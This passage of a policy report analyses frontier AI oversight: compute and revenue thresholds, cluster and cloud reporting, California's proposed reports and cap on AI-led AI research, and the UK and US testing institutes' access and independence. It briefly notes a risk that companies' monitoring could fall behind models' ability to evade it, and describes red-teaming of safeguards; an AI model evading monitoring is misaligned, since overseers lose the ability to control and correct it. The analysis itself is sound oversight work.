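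Assuming the bill does include the financial tests, Sacks's "eventually" is still partly justified. At the costs estimated earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million today and would cost $3.5 million in five years. The compute test would then exclude few serious developers, so coverage would depend almost entirely on the financial tests. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue that triples every year would pass $500 million in a little over two years. Established software firms could pass it too, once most of their products include AI and they have to count the income as AI revenue. The rules could therefore reach many medium-sized technology companies over time, unless the yearly review raised the figures. However, a company with $500 million in annual revenue is much larger than what people usually call a start-up, so the objection is stronger for established software companies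 than for the young firms Sacks wants to protect.

### Four cases

The following hypothetical cases show how the tests differ in practice:

- **Efficient laboratory:** An American company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models at hacking, and plans to sell access worldwide. It has $200 million in revenue, all from AI, and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research.
- **Small fine-tuner:** An American firm with $20 million in revenue and $10 million in research spending takes an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses another 2 × 10^24 to make the model better at finding software flaws.
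- **Internal model:** An American company with $10 billion in AI revenue and $5 billion in AI research spending trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Only its own researchers use it.
- **Foreign open-weight model:** A Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It has $150 million in AI revenue and $400 million in AI research spending.

| Test | Efficient laboratory | Small fine-tuner | Internal model | Foreign open-weight model |
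|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Classified cyber test (US order) | Probably | Depends on score and exemptions | Only if the developer offers it for testing | Probably not |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU presumption and designation | Yes | No | Usually not | Only by designation |
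| Anthropic's combined test | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Whether Anthropic's test covers the efficient laboratory depends heavily on the laboratory's finances. If it spent $900 million on research, it would fall outside the test even though its model would be just as good at hacking. The capability test directly measures the ability that worries officials, but participation under the US order is voluntary, and nobody outside the government can be sure where the threshold is.

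Under the one-third rule, the European Commission wouldn't treat the small fine-tuner as the provider of the modified model, because the firm used only 5% of the original compute. The original developer could still have duties for the original model. In the United States, the order's wording would cover the modified model if it scored high enough, whatever the firm's size. But the framework may be narrower. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the plan would leave such models out. Because price and openness have little to do with hacking ability, the exemption could exclude a cheap open model that scored high enough for the order to cover it.

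The company tests work best for the internal model because they don't depend on a release. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would publish a risk report every six months, which would also cover any internal model substantially riskier than those it offers to customers. California's compute threshold also makes the company a frontier developer, but the state would learn about the risks only from the company's confidential summaries. The EU's rules apply to models on the market. An explanatory passage in the AI Act counts a model as on the market if the company's products for others depend on it or if its use affects people's rights, so a model used only for internal research would usually be exempt.

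Only the EU has a clear way to cover the foreign open-weight model, but the Commission would have to find it and make a case for designating it under Annex XIII. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the American plan covers only top-tier products from US developers. In June, R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) placed cheap open-weight models, including Chinese ones, below the order's threshold "for now", and quoted an AI entrepreneur who said that small models couldn't yet find security flaws independently. Falling compute requirements could soon make that assessment outdated. Even if the Commission designated the model, people could keep running copies they had already downloaded, and fining a company with no assets in Europe would be difficult.

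## Reporting computing clusters and the compute spent on AI research

A training threshold applies to one model at a time, so it doesn't show how much computing power a company has in total, or how much it uses for experiments that never become part of a released model. The Biden order required organisations to report large computing clusters, and California's November 2026 report recommends that developers also disclose how they divide their compute among training, serving customers and research.

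### Cluster thresholds

A computing cluster is a group of machines connected closely enough to work on one task. Under Executive Order 14110, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to tell the US government where it was and how much computing power it had. DatacenterDynamics quotes the definition, which covered a group of machines in a single data centre, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

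The 100,000 chips of the earlier examples, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, have exactly that capacity. For real chips, the number depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which, as DatacenterDynamics noticed, the order didn't specify:

| Chip and type of arithmetic | Peak speed in FLOP/s | Chips needed for 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | 321,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
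| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 51,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,000 |

Sparsity, a mode that skips some multiplications by zero, doubles the advertised speed, but developers seldom use it in training. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 kept the figure of 10^20 and excluded sparsity, so the last row would not have applied. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have changed little because H100 clusters commonly used 400-gigabit connections. The duty to report clusters ended along with the order in January 2025.

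A cluster threshold identifies who could train a very large model quickly, but it misses developers who are willing to take longer. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 of the chips in the example would reach 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, although their capacity is only a sixth of the threshold. The order also counted each data centre separately, so a company with five sites of 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s each would have had nothing to report, despite a total capacity four times the threshold.

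The 10^20 threshold will also become outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100 chips, whose combined capacity was almost exactly at the threshold. If that growth continued until December 2026, capacity would have doubled four times, so the largest site would have about sixteen times the capacity Colossus 1 started with, and many ordinary sites would exceed the threshold. This matters less than it does for training thresholds that trigger heavy duties, since reporting a location and a capacity takes little work. An older cluster can also still train a model of 10^26 FLOP as fast as it could when it was new.

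A list of large clusters would include many machines not used for frontier models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, 2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. In some cases, the list would also name a cluster's owner instead of the developer using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns because some developers mostly rent from cloud companies. To find out who is training a model on a rented cluster, officials have to ask the cloud company about its customers.

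### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. Until the department set better criteria, the Biden order defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer could therefore have kept a model outside the interim definition by training it for longer on a smaller cluster.

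The department hadn't finalised this proposal when President Trump revoked the order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs. The part about verifying identities kept its legal basis because it rested on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered domestic customers too. The bill would have required anyone operating a computing cluster to have written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a model it covered, and to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train one. SB 53 places no such duty on cloud companies.

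Customer identification works best against a developer that rents all its compute from one provider. A customer that bought 4 × 10^25 FLOP from each of three providers would have 1.2 × 10^26 in total, and none of the three would see a run above the threshold. Each provider would also have to rely largely on the customer to say what the chips were being used for.

### California's proposed reports and cap

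California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. Wiblin adds that companies would report quarterly how they divide all their compute, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

The concern behind both measures is recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California defines as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. If AI systems did most of the work of building better ones, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, and people would have less chance to understand or correct what was happening. An August 2026 report on automated AI research by the think tank IFP describes three ways this could go wrong. Dangerous abilities in fields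 such as biology could appear before anyone has built defences. Companies' monitoring could fall further behind their models' ability to evade it. A company could gain great power by keeping for itself models far more capable than any the public can use.

AI systems already do a substantial part of this research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI system leads a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. The estimate is rough because Claude did the grading. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records, had Claude study how staff and AI systems carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude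 rate how automated the work was. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

It is much less certain whether this work is speeding up AI progress. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest faster improvement since its Mythos models, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. Even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for example if developers run short of data. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US institute until 2026, expects much faster gains within a year or two (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

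This uncertainty is a good argument for the reports, which would give officials evidence on the question, but a weaker one for using a cap now. IFP wants governments to prepare ways of slowing automated research, but it doesn't claim that the present level of automation justifies using them.

Both measures are recommendations with no binding force until the legislature acts, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out. Lawmakers return on 7 December. Wiblin describes two ways to avoid the usual wait until January 2028. An urgency bill would apply as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed by simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

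The cap has less political support than the rest of the plan. According to Wiblin, who considers the cap the most important part, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report and named several of its proposals, but not the cap. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists the topics that Newsom asked for in September, and compute is not among them either.

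### Two companies with the same training total

Suppose two companies each run 200,000 of the example chips at 40% utilisation. In a 90-day quarter, each company uses about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each also trains one new model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. They divide the rest differently:

| Use of compute in the quarter | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 1.2 × 10^26 (19%) | 1.2 × 10^26 (19%) |
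| Serving customers | 4.0 × 10^26 (65%) | 1.5 × 10^26 (24%) |
| Research led by people | 0.7 × 10^26 (11%) | 0.8 × 10^26 (13%) |
| Research led by AI systems | 0.3 × 10^26 (5%) | 2.7 × 10^26 (44%) |

Both models exceed the American threshold by the same amount, and a cluster report would show the same capacity for both companies. Only a breakdown of how each company uses its compute would show that Company B devotes nine times as much to research led by AI systems. Much of that compute would never appear in any model's training total, because it goes to experiments the company discards and to inference by its research agents.

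The quarterly risk summaries that California already receives would not reliably reveal the difference. IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research, so Company B could describe its risk assessments without mentioning the 44%.

A cluster report would make the quarterly figures easier to check. Each company's chips could perform at most 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the quarter, so an inspector could check whether the declared uses implied oddly low utilisation, as they could for a single training run.

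### What counts as AI research

Company B's share depends on which operations count as the AI system's research. An agent that designs an experiment uses some compute to plan it and write the code, and the experiment may use far more. If the agents used 0.2 × 10^26 of Company B's 2.7 × 10^26 operations and their experiments used the other 2.5 × 10^26, a rule that counted only the agents would give a share of 3% instead of 44%.

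The agents themselves can still use considerable compute. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at OpenAI's list prices. That would rent 50 H100 chips for 24 hours at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, but the agents probably used less compute than this because list prices include a margin.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how much human involvement takes research out of the category. Anthropic uses an automation scale developed by Epoch AI, with six levels from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, Claude collaborates, doing large parts of the work under close human direction, and at AL4 it leads the task. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL3 or above, 26% was at AL4, and none was at AL5. These are shares of work, not compute, but they show how much the choice of level would affect what a cap covers. The governor's definition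 of recursive self-improvement, which allows no human input, is closest to AL5, so a cap that used it literally would not restrict any of the work that Anthropic measured.

IFP suggests that companies break down their compute into categories that would be easier to apply: pre-training, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, other post-training, research outside training (such as generating synthetic data or designing experiments), and serving customers. It also proposes comparing the compute spent on experiments designed by AI systems with the compute spent on experiments designed by people. Most of these categories describe what the chips did, which company records can show. It is harder to establish who designed an experiment when a researcher and an AI agent worked on it together.

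Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to avoid a cap. A company could have an employee approve each experiment with a click and call the research human-led. It could also give its research agents an ordinary customer account and count their compute as customer service, or move the research to an affiliate. A law could prevent the last two by counting all compute used by the company and its affiliates. The first is harder to prevent, because an inspector would have to judge whether the employee really considered each experiment.

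### Commercial secrecy

Competitors could learn from a detailed breakdown of compute that a company was preparing a large training run or had found a method worth investing in. IFP thinks companies can manage these concerns because the leading ones already understand most of the general science. It also thinks the public interest outweighs the remaining concerns, except in the case of some breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. It still opposes a legal duty to disclose this information and would limit mandatory public disclosure to matters such as how companies manage risk. OpenAI goes further and wants the law to require public reports on indicators of recursive self-improvement.

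California could keep the figures confidential, as it already does with the summaries of internal risk. That would protect companies' plans, but outside researchers could not check the figures or compare them with test results. A reasonable compromise would be to give the details only to the state and publish broad categories one or two quarters later.

Some companies already publish part of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, one of which is how compute is divided. For a sample week in July, Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research, and about 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and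 capability equally, so the safety figures are conservative.

Anthropic's safety percentages put an upper limit on the figure California wants, though they measure something different. Research carried out by AI can have used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week (0.06 / 0.12), because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. Companies may therefore worry that competitors could work out unpublished information from a few published percentages.

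### Whether the share tracks progress

Research led by AI systems can grow while its share of a company's compute stays the same. Suppose California capped that share at 20%. Company B could comply by cutting this research from 2.7 × 10^26 to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter, or by leaving it unchanged and expanding other work until the company's total reached 13.5 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter.

Better methods weaken the cap further. The effective amount of research can be written as:

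E = s × K × m

Here, s is the share of compute used for research led by AI systems, K is the company's total compute, and m is how much research each unit of compute yields compared with the start. If Company B's total compute triples within a year and its methods become twice as productive, a 20% share gives 0.2 × 18.6 × 10^26 × 2, the equivalent of 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter. That is nearly three times the amount before the cap. The cap would still slow Company B compared with a 44% share, but it would not stop the company's automated research from growing.

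A cap on the absolute amount of compute would prevent this kind of growth through expansion, but not through better methods. It would also set the same limit for large and small companies, whereas a cap on the share of compute allows the largest companies the most automated research. The quarterly reports should therefore include amounts as well as percentages.

Quarterly averages can also hide short bursts. A company that put 80% of its compute into AI-led research for three weeks and 5% for the other ten would report about 22%. In the most worrying scenarios IFP considers, large jumps in capability could come every week or even every day, so a quarterly report might arrive too late.

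A cap could also hold back safety research. In Anthropic's sample week, safety work made up twice as large a share of AI-run research as of AI research overall, so a general cap would affect it disproportionately. Exempting safety research would avoid this but give companies another label to misuse. According to IT之家, Anthropic says safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so a low share of compute would not prove that a company neglected safety.

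The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would base reporting on evidence of a model's ability instead of a compute share. According to IFP, developers would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. This rule would cover a very efficient research agent that used little compute. Like other capability tests, though, it could give later notice than compute figures, which could show a sharp rise in the compute a company gives to AI-led research.

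## The UK and US institutes: legal basis, access and independence

The UK and the US have no national law that requires developers to report training compute or provide models for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, now called CAISI, can therefore access an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. UK ministers and the US administration can also change the institutes' work without legislative approval, and both have done so repeatedly.

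### The UK institute's legal basis

AISI originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. His government put £100 million into a group of experts led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, which soon became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Sunak announced that a permanent institute would take over its work, with Hogarth as chair.

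The founding document gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, researching AI safety, and sharing information with governments, companies and the public. It also stated that the institute was not a regulator.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and narrowed its remit to weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. It would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. Kyle's *Letter AI Security Institute*, sent to Parliament, cites a warning that risks may also come "from the models themselves", which suggests that the government was still interested in models that act against their developers' wishes.

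No Act of Parliament establishes AISI, so Kyle could make these changes by announcement, and the government could move the institute between departments just as easily. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke the department up. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* lists AISI as moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The Cabinet Office is now responsible both for getting civil servants to use AI and for an institute whose findings may discourage that use.

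### How AISI gets models and what it can do about them

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), said that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested over 30 since November 2023. DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 also gives more than 30, so the number is probably a minimum that nobody had updated. The figure doesn't show how many models AISI tested before release, when the results could still affect the launch.

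Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Developers have at times given it very good access. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days later, according to The Indian Express (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and its sister model Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

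In return, AISI's red team looks for ways around a model's safeguards and shares what it finds with the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. Some of AISI's staff come from the intelligence agencies, and it works with Britain's national security bodies, so it can draw on knowledge of weapons and attacks that a private company may lack.

AISI can't demand documents, delay a release or fine anyone. In January 2026, Narayan (2026) was asked in a written question what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI considered a serious risk because it could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AISI itself could only warn the developer, warn ministers and publish.

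A warning to ministers can still influence policy. In late 2026 AISI officials wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risks from AI. He then committed to pushing for major safeguards before Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions happened around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced him. One commentator quoted by The Week credits both the letter and the attack.

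The government doesn't disclose which developers are cooperating. Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, and an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". A developer could therefore stop cooperating without the public knowing, unless the company, a parliamentary committee or a journalist revealed it.

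### AISI's money, publications and independence

The Indian Express puts the government's multi-year backing for AISI at £360 million, or about $480 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News, puts the American institute's annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's. That implies about $80 million a year for AISI, or £60 million at the same exchange rate, so £360 million would last about six years.

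In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of spending at the estimated rate of $80 million a year, but its effect on the annual budget depends on how many years it covers. A year's spending at that rate is only a little more than half of the $140 million estimated earlier for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP.

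City AM's *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco* reports that AISI had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, when the government announced a second office in San Francisco. Two years later, AISI had about 100 staff. It pays less than the companies it tests, so it can't rely on money to keep people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless credit it with bringing top technical talent into government, and call its technical staff its most critical asset.

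AISI has become more open about individual models. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five models that it didn't name. When it published its findings on Mythos, it named the model and did so within a week of the announcement. It also publishes research and a report on trends in frontier AI. Testers in the United States and several other countries use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. The institute doesn't publish everything, because some of its work contributes to national security.

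AISI relies on developers for access, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them, but there is little sign that it has been. According to The Indian Express, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, and developers continued to submit models. This isn't conclusive, because outsiders see only what AISI chooses to publish and can't tell whether it has softened or withheld other findings.

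Parliament has less hold over AISI than it would over a body with its own statute, which could require annual reports or appearances before committees. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left the committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute then offered a date when Parliament was in recess. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and work. The delay may have been just poor administration, but the committee could not cite any legal duty specific to AISI.

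### The threat to AISI's access in 2026

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that AISI's operating model, which depends on seeing the most advanced models before release, "has been under threat". The evidence comes mainly from events between June and October, and most of it concerns the American government.

On 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Read literally, the controls applied to British civil servants too. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic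 said the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

De Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and quotes a senior US official explaining that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

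On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

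Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement 40 days before the Telegraph's report. AISI did not lose all access, however, since it had tested Astra.

A rule that the United States tests models first doesn't have to exclude AISI, but it can leave AISI very little time to test before launch. If a developer finished a model 35 days before launch and American officials took 30 days to review it, AISI would have five days, or none if the developer finished the model a week later.

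The threat was therefore real, but narrower than a general loss of goodwill. No developer is known to have refused AISI purely by its own choice, though Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 remain unclear. The episode also shows the limits of what a British law could achieve. Parliament could require companies that sell AI models in Britain to submit them for testing, but it couldn't lift an American export control, and a company unable to comply with both might sell its model elsewhere.

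Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it do more research on problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions, and that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers. Supporting an industry would go beyond AISI's remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen its mandate. Neither would replace the information AISI gets from testing unreleased models.

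### The US institute before June 2026

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the institute to President Biden's executive order that year. The institute survived the order's revocation because the department could keep running it. Neither it nor its British counterpart has its own statute.

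In August 2024 the US institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It worked closely with the UK institute at the time, and later that year the two jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published reports on both.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact in government and presented the change as a break with regulation. Axios found that CAISI continued to test models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, although Axios had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI.

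CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes what they allow:

- CAISI can test models before release, and again afterwards.
- Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still know the answer, so testers learn more about its abilities when it doesn't refuse.
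- Experts from other agencies may take part, through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce that CAISI convenes.
- Testing can take place in classified settings.

NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI policy. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A change of government can affect the terms of access as well as the institute's name. The announcement doesn't specify how long before release a developer has to provide a model, or what happens if the developer declines.

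By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. This total can't be compared directly with AISI's count of 30-odd models, because CAISI counted evaluations and one model can go through several. The unreleased models matter more than the total, because no transparency report covers a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

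### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Some trade publications date it to 21 May, probably because of an earlier draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical text in late May and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed the event. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was cutting the period of early government access from 90 days to 30.

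The order gave most of the work to security agencies. The text that the White House published makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) responsible for developing the classified cyber tests and the voluntary access scheme. They had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST when he decides which models the order covers. The Treasury also leads a new clearinghouse, with the NSA and CISA, that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

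The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI was already testing unreleased models for five leading developers. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected it to have a meaningful role, because much of the government's technical expertise is there. That seems to have happened, since by October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the institute as part of the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. But CAISI takes part because other agencies choose to involve it, and they could stop doing so without amending the order.

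Developers can now give the government early access through an agreement with CAISI or under the order. Testing under a CAISI agreement can cover biology and chemistry as well as hacking, while the order's benchmarks assess only cyber ability. The order provides for up to 30 days of access before the planned release to trusted partners, who may get the model well before the public. If partners have the model for three weeks before the public launch, officials could see it up to 51 days before that launch.

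Both routes are formally voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in June that officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describing government approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request about AISI, which supports the general worry. But CAISI has no approval power of its own, and the order rules out using its provisions to create one.

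### Directors, budget and publications at the US institute

CAISI had two directors and an acting director between April and July 2026. The first director, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic. The administration dismissed him within days, according to AP, and Axios reports that he served for four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

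NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also served as the institute's acting head. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but AP found none in place on 8 November. A temporary head can keep tests running, but has less standing to negotiate with developers or resist pressure from other parts of the government.

The institute's $10 million is also very little for testing models. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, it would rent about 570 H100 chips for a year and leave nothing for salaries. Developers can reduce this cost by running the models on their own machines, but that makes the testers more dependent on the developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. It has an interest in a government tester that it knows and that can't regulate it, but that doesn't make the request wrong.

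By August 2026 the institute had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress had begun to ask why. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the institute. The June order's classified tests might explain why some reports stopped, but not why reports on unclassified work stopped too. Without these reports, outsiders can no longer judge whether the tests are any good or whether developers fix the problems they reveal.

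The institute became CAISSI in the autumn, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name. On 29 September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence and non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Staff reporting to the White House

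On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A month later AP reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI remained part of the Commerce Department.

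Critics told AP that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the institute might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts should do such work. The administration wants American companies to stay ahead in AI, so the people supervising the testers would not welcome a finding that one of those companies' models is unsafe.

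Others expect the institute to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. The June order partly supports this argument, because it gives Kratsios and Cairncross, through their posts, an advisory role in deciding which models the order covers, but gives NIST none. A tester who reports to those two men is therefore closer to the decision than one who reports only to NIST.

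The institute had stopped publishing by August, two months before anyone reported the planned move, so the move can't simply have caused it to stop. But according to The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage the institute, so White House influence could have begun before the institute stopped publishing. The reports of October and November mention no increase in funding.

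AISI's experience shows that an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. The British government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in July and promised it £120 million three months later, and nobody has reported a halt in its publications. CAISI's position is worse because it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing, which makes political interference easier to carry out and harder to detect. There is no direct evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

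Cairncross is one of the officials to whom CAISSI's staff would report, but his office also made the September request to keep new models from AISI. That request was an attempt to control when a foreign institute can check the same models, and an independent second test is most useful when the first tester is under political pressure.

### The Super Intelligence Force and outside auditors

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The force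 reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report would be due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

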